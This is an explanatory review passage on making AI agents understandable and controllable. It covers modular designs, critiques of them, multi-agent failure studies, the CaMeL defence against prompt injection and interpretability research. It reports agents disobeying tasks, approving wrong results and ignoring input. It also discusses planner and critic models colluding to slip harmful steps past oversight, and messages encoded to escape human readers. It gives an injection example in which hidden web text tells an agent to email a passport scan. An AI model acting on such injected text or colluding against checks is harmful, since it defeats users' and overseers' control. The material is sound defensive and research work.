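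Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested two further safeguards. A model less capable than the one doing the planning, such as GPT-4, could grade every plan for danger, and the program would block any plan that failed. Developers could also keep the planning model at about GPT-4's level and improve its memory and tools, but developers have since improved all three. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents were the safest kind if people were going to invest in agents, but they did not recommend building agents in general and thought it might be safer to build none.

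### Separate proposers, critics and executors

In the "open agency" model of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, an overseer doesn't have to follow an agent's thoughts. People give a task to several generative models, which produce competing plans. Separate critics compare the plans and help people choose. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Drexler contrasts this with a "unitary agent", a single system that has its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out.

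Drexler mentions travel planning as an everyday case. For a trip to Lisbon, two models might each propose itineraries, and a third might look for hidden costs. The user would choose, and a booking program that can spend at most 500 euros would buy the ticket, so no part of the system could both form a plan and carry it out. An auditor could then compare the bill with the plan.

The plan is readable because the systems that execute it must be able to interpret it as actions. Critics can also reject any plan that comes with a poor explanation. But Drexler is willing to let the models that generate and test proposals exchange messages that people can't read, since even human engineers find ordinary language inadequate for design. If agents stopped thinking in words, that would undermine most of Herd's case but much less of Drexler's.

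A single powerful system could fill every role in Drexler's model under different prompts, so critics are easy to add. Drexler wanted the arrangement to tolerate models that usually do roughly what people intend but sometimes make serious mistakes, so he limited what any single proposal or action can affect. He didn't explain how to make critics independent when they are copies of the proposer, or how much capability an agent would lose if its long-term memory had to stay auditable. One reader objected that models talking to each other in English would learn to encode information in it that people would miss.

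David Dalrymple, who had worked alongside Drexler, developed the idea into a more ambitious "open agency architecture". It uses mathematical proof (formal verification) to check proposed actions against a detailed model of the world. He later led Safeguarded AI, a programme with a similar aim, at the British government research agency ARIA.

### Keeping the reasoning within human limits

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London company Conjecture, proposed changing how AI systems reason so that they would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The strongest chess programs win by methods that people struggle to follow. Conjecture wanted systems that stay within roughly human ability and fail in human ways, because societies have long experience of managing both. It credited Ought and Paul Christiano, among others, with proposing similar ideas.

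The company used the word "Magic" for any computation that works for reasons nobody understands. It planned to use as little Magic as possible and to mark every place that used it. It compared this approach to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to label code that gives up this protection as "unsafe". Its test of success was whether people could replace the humans in any organisation with these systems without greatly changing how the organisation behaves.

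Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. Three readers who spent a few hours on the proposal published questions about it, including what its building blocks were and what would count as an experiment in the programme. They also doubted that understanding a system's present abilities would reveal its future ones, since a complete understanding of a two-year-old's brain might not show what that brain could do at thirty. They asked whether the approach could compete with unrestricted systems unless governments banned Magic.

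Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) outlined an answer to part of this. The company would assemble workflows from components, using the most specialised model that could do each job, and users would be able to read and edit the steps. It ruled out the autonomous agents that Herd's case starts from. It also promised "guarantees about what the system will do" but did not explain how to obtain them.

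*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, by two of the founders (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), made cognitive emulation the last of five phases. The earlier, more modest phases included a platform for short programs that call language models and a programming language called CTAC, which was still an early proof of concept. Reviewers would be able to read a program before it ran, pause it while it ran and study the record afterwards.

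The founders admitted that a system made of readable parts can still become messy. They pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and stores each skill it learns as a small program. One run produced sensible skills such as "craftChest", but also clumsy ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2". XCON's engineers had a similar problem as their rules multiplied. In March 2026 Connor Leahy announced that Conjecture was shutting down, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI.

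### What the arguments take for granted

All of these proposals assume that the text drives the agent's actions. This assumption failed for the travel agent, which always chose the middle-priced trip regardless of the stored budget. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of early evidence that models sometimes leave out what really influenced an answer when they explain it, but could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Drexler's proposal depends less on the assumption for an agent's thoughts, but his executors must still follow the plan that the user approved. The text must also mean the same thing to the models as to the people reading it.

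The argument from memory holds only if everything important passes through the text. It fails if developers retrain the model on the agent's experience or store the agent's memory as vectors. It may also fail in an ordinary agent, because all fifty calls for the Lisbon trip use the same weights. If those weights already dispose the model towards a hidden aim, each call can serve that aim without a written reminder from the previous call.

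Critics and checkers help only if they catch the proposer's mistakes, which is less likely when one model fills both roles. Somebody also has to read the results, or trust a tool to read them, and be able to stop the agent in time. Developers also have to keep the structure even if a less readable design works better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to be more capable than rival systems, and thought customers would prefer systems they could understand. Conjecture, by contrast, expected its route to advanced AI to be slower.

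## The case that modules move the problem instead of solving it

An engineer who splits an agent into a memory, a planner and a checker still has to find out what goes on inside the planner. Sceptics of modular design suspect that most of what makes the agent hard to understand was in the planner from the start, and that labelling it as a module only makes the problem look smaller. They add that splitting the agent means someone must also understand how the parts affect one another.

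### A name is a claim that somebody has to check

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) mocked AI researchers, himself included, for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they needed to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

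*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extends the complaint to benchmarks. A benchmark with "question answering" in its title measures a narrow version of that skill, and a program can score well on it by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. An engineer who picks a model as the planner because it did well on a "planning" test may therefore be relying on two wishful names, the test's and the module's.

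If the checker in the Lisbon travel agent is renamed G0034, following McDermott's treatment, all that remains is a prompt, a trained model and a long run of messages reading "approved". None of these shows that anything compared a price with a budget.

A module's name can now affect what the module does, which it couldn't in 1976. Renaming a procedure in an ordinary program doesn't change what the program does, but in a language-model agent the name is often part of the prompt ("you are the checker"), so it affects the output. This makes the label less empty but harder to judge, because the model will produce text that sounds like a checker's whether or not it has checked anything. An engineer can measure the name's effect by removing it from the prompt and rerunning a batch of old requests.

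According to Ireson-Paine's summary, McDermott also warned against the belief, held by some researchers, that all their problems would be solved if only modules could communicate in natural language. In 2009, Ireson-Paine suspected that far fewer people still made this mistake. The modules in these agents now do communicate in natural language, and they have to work out what a phrase with "the" refers to, which is one of the difficulties McDermott discussed. A planner might write "book the earlier flight", meaning the one that leaves earlier in the day, and the booking module might buy the one the planner mentioned earlier in the list, even though both messages look fine in the log.

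A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for language agents imagined an agent that stores the opposite of every task in its task list, then reverses each entry before acting on it. With "do not write a poem" on its list, the agent would write one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that an agent's architecture determines what its stored text does, so anyone who knows the architecture can translate the list. This translation works when the reversal is in the program's code, which an engineer can read. But if a model had learned to treat certain phrases in an unusual way, the translation would be somewhere in its weights, where nobody could look it up.

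Defenders of modules can accept nearly all of this. McDermott's test requires a separate piece of program to rename and examine, which an end-to-end network doesn't have. An engineer can also use the label "checker" to work out which right answers to compare the module's output with. Trained modules may not pass that comparison, but experiments can test whether they do.

### Where the hard part goes

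*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) responds to Drexler's proposal that many AI services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources, would together outperform people at a wide range of work. Ngo doubted that the work would divide like that, and used writing his response as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

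Ngo accepted that advanced AI will have modules but thought that people wouldn't be able to specify them. He expected modules that emerge in training to outperform those whose roles and interfaces people have specified, or can even understand, because nobody knows how the best cognitive structures work. A designer could call any useful piece of computation a service, but each lobe of the human brain would then count as one, and dividing the brain up in this way wouldn't make a person any safer.

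Even good services need something to combine them. A fixed program can call the planner, the chooser and the checker in the same order for every trip. But no programmer has written down the order for organising a conference in Lisbon, so a coordinating model has to work out which modules to use over several months. Ngo thought that such a coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other modules to pursue them. He also expected owners to take people out of the process to save time. A chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it has little reason to stay involved.

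He summarized the problem as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the control of advanced AI, made this argument more bluntly in 2022. He addressed it to an "Imaginary Eric", who he warned might not match the real Drexler. He argued that either the separate services "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem with it. He meant the problem of keeping a system directed at what its makers intend, especially when its abilities suddenly extend to many new domains. Soares saw Drexler's plan as an attempt to avoid this problem. He expected undivided systems to become dangerous before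 people with divided ones could do anything about it.

Drexler answered that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The roles in his open agency model limit what a system may do, however capable it is. When asked about Soares's dilemma, he replied that it rests on confusing his older proposal about services with his argument about collusion, which contains "no assumption that intelligence must be limited".

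This accepts half of the dilemma, because at least one part will be very capable and safety depends on the other parts catching whatever it does wrong. But those parts might help it instead. A planner could slip something into a plan, and a critic that preferred the same outcome could approve it. Drexler thinks designers can make such collusion fragile, because it fails if even one system exposes it. They can use many systems with different training, limit communication between them, and reward any system that reports a problem.

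Critics of this argument imagine twenty systems, all much smarter than people, that would each do better by cooperating with the others. Such systems might well find a way to cooperate that no designer had thought of. Drexler responded that anyone who wants to dismiss a promising approach on those grounds needs something like a theorem. Nobody has produced one, or proved that the safeguards would hold. Dalrymple, whose architecture grew out of Drexler's, found it plausible that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but only with careful design and a large number of systems. With just two systems and no constraints, he expected collusion to become almost certain as they approached superintelligence. The most common arrangement in practice, one planner and one checker, is much closer to that two-system case than to the carefully designed one with many systems.

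Dalrymple also acknowledged that one stage of his architecture would contain enough general intelligence to worry Soares. He was relying on the architecture's formal checks so that people would not have to trust that stage.

Ngo thought a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified one, but he didn't expect developers to stop at services. His prediction that services needing the same abilities would merge has held up well, since developers now commonly use the same general model for every role in an agent.

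### Good parts in a bad whole

Even without any collusion, modules that each follow their instructions and pass their own tests can produce a bad result together. A flight module and a hotel module that each keep to a user's 500-euro budget can spend 900 euros between them. Or if one module retries any payment that hasn't gone through within a minute, and another takes ninety seconds to process payments on busy days, the user pays twice.

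*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws on earlier safety engineering work to argue that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. It concludes that checking each part cannot replace checking the whole system. Some properties of the parts do carry over to the whole if the designer plans for it. For example, limits of 300 euros for flights and 200 for hotels guarantee a total of at most 500, but good judgement and honesty in each module don't guarantee the same qualities in the whole system.

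The best-known count of what goes wrong in practice is by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected records of language-model agents working in teams on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Human experts read 150 of the records closely and derived fourteen kinds of failure from them. A language model, which agreed with expert labels 94% of the time in a validation test, then labelled 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks. The failures fell into three groups:

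| Group | Share of failures | Commonest kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking about something unclear (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Approving wrong results (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), finishing too early (6.2%) |

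In one record, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had the documentation, which required a phone number as the username, but it didn't tell the supervisor and tried the email address anyway.

Only some of these failures support the sceptics' case. An agent that repeats a finished step may simply be a weak part, and the models were of GPT-4's generation, which newer ones have long overtaken. The counts also can't show whether a single agent would have failed at the same tasks. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Cemri and her colleagues redesigned ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have roles such as chief executive and programmer, without changing the underlying model. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on one set of programming tasks from 25% to 34%. A new workflow, in which the agents kept revising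 until a senior agent confirmed that they had dealt with every review, raised it to 41%. The arrangement of the parts had been causing a good share of the failures, which supports the sceptics' diagnosis but also gives engineers a reason to work on the arrangement.

Later studies find similar failures in different proportions. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model. The most common errors in failed runs were ignoring the other model's input and approving wrong results. Ignored input had made up only 1.9% of failures in the earlier count. Here it was a particular problem on software repairs when the agent did not decide when to consult. A log of such a run would show that the agent received advice, which might reassure a reviewer who didn't check whether the agent used it.

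The list of fourteen kinds is also far from complete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failures that developers reported on GitHub, and 63% belonged to types with no counterpart among the fourteen. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds agents that work for different people and keep information private. An act that is loyal to one person can then be a failure towards another. For example, a traveller's agent is doing its job when it doesn't tell a hotel's agent the most the traveller would pay, but withholding information is a failure on the older list.

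### A checker with the planner's blind spots

One mistake can travel a long way through a team of agents. *AgentAsk* (2025) reports an audit of 824 execution logs in which annotators classified each message between agents, and it identifies single errors that cascade down a chain as a fundamental cause of failure. The usual defence is a checker, and its value depends on a conditional probability:

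P(bad plan gets through) = P(planner errs) × P(checker misses it, given that the planner erred)

Suppose the planner makes errors on 10 of 100 requests. If the checker catches nine of them, one bad plan gets through. But a checker built on the same model as the planner may accept the same wrong answers. If it catches only two, eight bad plans get through with its approval. Testing the checker on random faulty plans won't reveal this, because the dangerous plans are the ones this planner tends to produce.

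Models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (Random guesses among three wrong options would match a third of the time.) Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so a checker from another company may not be very independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

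When agents criticise one another, they can also discard a correct answer that one of them had found. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These single cases are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but they do show why an overseer should not give much weight to agreement among agents.

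Many checks are also shallow. In one record that Cemri and colleagues collected, ChatDev's reviewing agents passed a chess program that compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. A different model in the reviewer's role might have made the same mistake, but a test that fed the program an illegal move would have caught the error.

### Structure that doesn't rely on trust

Ordinary code does not share a language model's blind spots. In the 2025 count, 28% of the failures were repeating finished steps or not recognising when to stop, and a programmer can prevent much of that with a list of completed steps and a limit on the number of rounds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) takes this approach to investigations by language models. Fixed code tracks the investigation's state, ends it and handles verification, which leaves the model with smaller pieces of reasoning.

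*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that uses structure to enforce a security property. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a hotel's web page could contain invisible text telling any AI agent to email the user's passport scan to a stranger. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stretch of text, and it may follow instructions in either.

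CaMeL separates planning from reading. Suppose the user asks it to book the hotel that Ana recommended in her last email and to send her the confirmation. A planning model receives this request but not the email. It writes a short program: find Ana's last email, extract the hotel's name, book it, send the confirmation to Ana. A different model reads the email and returns the name. This second model has no tools, so it cannot book or send anything.

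Even if an attacker's instruction in the email completely misleads the reading model, the model can only return a wrong value. The program has no step that sends a passport scan, and nothing in the email can add one.

A wrong value can still do damage. If the program had to take Ana's address from the email as well, the attacker could substitute another address and receive the confirmation. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that labels every value with its origin and who may see it. Before each action, the interpreter checks it against written policies, such as a ban on sending travel documents to an address that came from an email. If the action would break a policy, the interpreter blocks it or prompts the user.

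The guarantee holds no matter how easily the reading model is fooled, and it covers the whole system because every value passes through the interpreter. People have to trust the interpreter and the policies, which are ordinary code they can read and test. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes email, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL does not protect against harm that the policies allow, such as a misleading summary of an email or a bad plan from the planning model itself.

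## The case for inspecting trained networks directly

CaMeL's interpreter can block a forbidden email, but it cannot show why the planning model wrote a bad plan. Every language-model agent described so far contains a trained network, and an overseer cannot see inside it by reading only the messages between modules. Some researchers prefer to study the network itself. They look for the parts it forms during training, or change the training to make those parts easier to find, without deciding in advance that it must contain a planner or a checker.

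The numbers that flow through a network are its computation, so engineers can study them without relying on labels, messages or written reasoning, all of which can misdescribe what a module did. If an engineer changes the numbers that seem to represent the budget and the agent picks a cheaper trip, the engineer has found part of the cause, even if "budget" is the wrong name for those numbers.

Direct inspection also suits the way developers build AI now. "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge," OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). If Ngo was right that the most effective cognitive structures will be ones nobody could have specified, people will have to find them after training. Developers also don't have to make a network less capable to let people study it.

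### Tracing one answer through a network

The obvious method, listing what each neuron responds to, mostly fails because a single neuron in a language model may respond to prices, Korean text and the names of rivers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is "superposition", in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

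Attribution graphs are one way around this. Researchers first train an auxiliary network that represents the model's activity as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features match concepts people recognise. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the model's next word, and draw the largest contributions as arrows. A graph for the travel agent might show features for "budget limit" and "price" contributing to one for "too expensive", which makes the model less likely to name trip C. To test the graph, researchers suppress a feature and check whether the answer changes as they would expect from the arrows.

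Anthropic, which developed these graphs, reported in 2025 that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Even a successful graph describes the auxiliary network, which only approximates the original, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with a second one also applies.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) credits the method with tracing a variety of behaviours in production models but identifies two gaps. First, the method doesn't fully explain attention, which a language model uses to select relevant earlier words. A graph could show that trip B's price affected the answer without showing why the model used that price and ignored trip C's. Second, the general connection strengths between features are noisy, so researchers have to calculate a new graph for each prompt. They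 can therefore learn little about the next customer's request from a clear graph of the Lisbon one.

### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one computation across many neurons.

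The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of internal parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

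One circuit closes a string of text with the matching quotation mark. An early neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can check it in minutes.

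A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Because a long enough list dilutes the average, the researchers predicted that the full model would close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Correctly predicting behaviour on related inputs is good evidence that an explanation is faithful, and few of the modular agents in earlier sections have passed such a demanding test.

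Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they will probably never match the best models. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while large language models have billions. They chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

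The researchers have a preliminary idea for getting some of the benefit of sparse models with less compute. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity. When they edited the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark. A similar edit on a different task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

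*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continues this line of work by testing whether a person can explain a single weight. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained, far more than in dense models, and that the weights equal to zero need no explanation.

### Modules that nobody designed

If ordinary networks already divide their work into parts, an overseer may not need sparse training. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain.

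Each problem came with a near-copy that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers gave every neuron i a score:

score(i) = [activity on the original − activity on the near-copy] × gradient(i)

The gradient measures how much a small change in that neuron would shift the model toward either answer. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the two problems and the answer is sensitive to that activity. For each task, the researchers took the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activity with values from the near-copies, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

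Disabling the neurons associated with one domain lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on tasks from that domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Language neurons were the most selective. Disabling them introduced grammatical errors but left most of the reasoning intact. GPT-2, a much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else. The finer divisions in the stronger models therefore probably reflect how those models solve the problems, and not just the vocabulary of each domain.

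Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Developers adopted this design to save computing power, but it may also help inspectors. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic (they respond to fewer unrelated concepts) than neurons in ordinary layers.

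Salomone and colleagues studied Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts, eight of them active for each token. They used the router's preferences to define six families of 16 experts, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge. They fixed these families and the rule for calling one a module before disabling any experts. To count as a module, a family had to meet two conditions. Removing it had to damage its own category more than removing 16 random experts did, and the damage to the worst-affected other category could be at most a third of the damage to its own.

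Three families passed on the measured values alone, but only the Arabic family still passed when the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty. Without it, the model's perplexity on Arabic text rose from 8.2 to 49. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty.) Among the other languages, perplexity rose most on English text, but by less than a quarter as much on the study's logarithmic scale.

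The two studies measured different things:

| | Six models, 24B to 123B | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Parts disabled | 0.1% of neurons | 16 of 128 experts |
| How researchers chose them | Estimated effect on the answer | How strongly the router favoured them for that kind of text |
| Categories | Four broad domains | Three languages, mathematics, code, general knowledge |
| Damage to other categories | Average over tasks | Worst-affected category |

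Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies categorize tasks. The code experts in Command A+ narrowly failed to qualify as a module because removing them also hurt mathematics. Han and colleagues group mathematics and code into one domain, formal reasoning, so they would have counted the same result as evidence for a module.

A test based on the average loss is also easier to pass than one based on the worst case. In the six-model study, disabling the neurons for physical reasoning lowered performance by 16.0% on other physical tasks and by an average of 4.1% in the other three domains. That average passes a one-third rule, which would allow 5.3%. But if it came from losses of 2%, 3% and 7.3%, the same neurons would fail a worst-case test. The average is enough for an overseer who wants to know where to look for a model's physical reasoning, but someone who plans to delete a dangerous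 ability and keep everything else intact needs the worst case.

An expert is also a large unit, and the experts the router favors aren't necessarily the ones the model's output depends on. Salomone and colleagues appear to have identified experts by number and disabled the expert with the same number in every layer, although expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next. A family of experts assembled this way could fail to be selective even if the model had cleaner groups elsewhere.

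Their own results depended on how they measured. Spanish passed the test by 0.002 and code failed it by 0.009, but when they repeated the test on a more precise copy of the model, Spanish failed too. Removing the code family had no measurable effect on the model's performance on 60 programming problems, but it made the model much worse at predicting the text of such problems. They conclude that nobody should trust a verdict of this kind until it has held up on different texts, with different measures and under a strict statistical rule.

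The choice of unit can even determine whether the same network appears modular. Suppose a network has two neurons, and one task uses the sum of their activities while another uses the difference. Disabling either neuron harms both tasks, so an inspector who tests neurons will find no modules. But if the inspector instead removes the sum and leaves the difference, one task fails and the other is unaffected.

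Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for combinations like these. In one type of small network, they compared two tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They scored how cleanly they could damage each task without damaging the other. Individual neurons scored 0.00. Sums and differences like those above, which amount to rotating the axes, scored 0.37, and a freer choice of combinations scored 0.47. But the search has to start from the two tasks, so it can't find a function that nobody thought to look for.

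### Training modules in

Developers could also build a network from separate modules and let training decide what each one does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this hope on artificial problems where they knew the right division of labour. Each problem came with a signal that selected a rule. With the numbers 1 and 2, for instance, one rule might add them to get 3 and another multiply them to get 2. The network had as many modules as there were rules, and combined their outputs like this:

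output = Σ p(m) · y(m)

Here y(m) is module m's answer and p(m) is the weight the network gives that answer. Ideally, each module would learn one rule and get all the weight whenever that rule applied.

Across about 20,000 trained networks with 2 to 32 rules, the modular ones usually outperformed undivided ones, but often only slightly. Networks in which the researchers assigned each rule to its own module did considerably better, especially when there were many rules. Training alone rarely produced that arrangement, even when the weights could depend only on the signal identifying the rule.

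Often some modules went almost unused while others handled several rules. The researchers measured this "collapse" as

C = 1 − R · (average weight of the least-used module)

where R is the number of modules. With four equally used modules, C is 1 − 4 × 0.25, or 0. If one module never contributes, C is 1. Collapse grew worse as the number of rules increased. These were small networks on toy problems, and larger models may behave differently, but the result shows why a developer can't just provide four boxes and expect four specialists.

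Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle trained small networks in a way that encouraged neurons that work together to cluster. They placed each neuron at a position on a plane and penalised long connections more than short ones. The networks controlled an agent on a tiny grid and formed separate clusters for horizontal and vertical movement. As the researchers raised the penalty, the agent's success rate fell moderately. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the networks also relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. An overseer would want to know about this side effect, because the agent had to avoid those obstacles.

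AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt in a language model, in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They took models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer to serve as experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one expert in each layer.

Specialisation came from 3,055 worked examples. GPT-4o assigned each sentence in their reasoning to an expert, and in the first stage of training each expert learned from the tokens assigned to it. In the second stage, the researchers froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. In the third, they trained everything together on 939,000 ordinary examples. The experts largely kept their roles through this stage, although nothing in it enforced those roles.

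The effects of removing each expert mostly matched its label. Removing the logic expert sharply reduced accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert hurt performance on every benchmark. On BBH, a varied set of reasoning problems, some tasks depended on several experts at once. The router's tendency to choose the social expert also had a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings of how much a sentence was about mental states.

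This specialisation didn't lower the benchmark scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained all the models on the same data and report that the specialised ones matched or outperformed both an ordinary model and a four-expert model without assigned roles. The four-expert model is the fairer comparison, because copying every layer greatly increases the number of weights. The project's web page, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), also shows higher scores after removing an unhelpful expert, but on two of the four benchmarks the researchers chose the best result from several removals, which biases those scores upward.

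The design lets an overseer see which expert handled each word and turn an expert off, but it doesn't show how an expert works internally. Each expert is a full copy of the original layers and can draw on all the preceding text, including words that other experts processed. An overseer who wants to know how the logic expert solved an equation still needs attribution graphs or a similar method.

### What a trace can miss

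Present methods are a long way from giving a complete account of any large model. At a researcher-day per circuit, a thousand simple behaviours would take one person about four working years, and complicated circuits would probably take longer than a day each. In the bracket circuit, for example, the main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other parts that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect people to need automated tools to understand larger circuits. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

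Covering too few inputs is as much of a problem as covering too little of the network. Researchers extract a circuit from a chosen set of examples, so it may not show what the same parts do on other inputs. Some parts of the quotation-mark circuit, for example, had additional roles on other kinds of code. If an AI travel agent behaved badly only when a customer mentioned a lawsuit, a circuit extracted from ordinary bookings could be small and accurate but useless for finding the fault.

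Ablation can also give false reassurance, because a network may have backups for the parts that are disabled. Salomone and colleagues disabled up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ shared most widely across categories, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell gradually, by only about 11 percentage points. In the six-model study, disabling the top social-reasoning neurons lowered performance on other social tasks by only 7.9%. Much of that ability therefore either lies outside the top 0.1% of neurons or has a backup.

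This matters most when an inspector looks for something harmful and doesn't find it. A search for signs of deception may find nothing because the model isn't deceptive, because the auxiliary network has no feature for that kind of deception, or because the search used the wrong examples. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important area such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything. The search would be more thorough within that area, but somebody would still have to choose examples in which the deception occurs.

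## Whether trained modules do what their labels say

Designers who assign each module a job in advance don't have to search the trained network for parts, but they still need to check that each module learned its job. Mittal and colleagues found that small networks on artificial problems rarely divided the work as intended. Neural module networks allow a similar check on real photographs and text, because each module's output is visible and a person can say what it should have been.

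### Are all the dogs black?

A neural module network answers a question by translating it into a short program and running that program on a picture or a passage of text. Most steps of the program are small trained networks. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal( count( find[dogs] ), count( filter[black]( find[dogs] ) ) )

An object detector first draws boxes around the things in the picture. The *find* module should give a high probability to every box that contains a dog. The *filter* module receives those probabilities and should keep only the boxes with black dogs. The *count* module turns each set of probabilities into a number, and the sentence is true if the two numbers match. For a picture of one black dog and one brown dog, the counts should be two and one, so the network should answer False. If it answered True, an inspector could look at the boxes to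 see whether *find* had missed the brown dog or *filter* had let it through.

Developers usually train these networks on final answers alone, though, and a "True" or "False" gives little information about which module made a mistake. For example, if *find* learns to select only the black dogs when given "There are two black dogs", *filter* can let everything through and *count* will still get the right number. The displayed program doesn't change, but anyone who reads "find[dogs]" as a list of all the dogs in the picture will be wrong.

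Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured "module-wise faithfulness", their term for how closely each module's output matches what it should be, given the module's label. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at a few examples, although one group had asked people to rate how clear the steps were.

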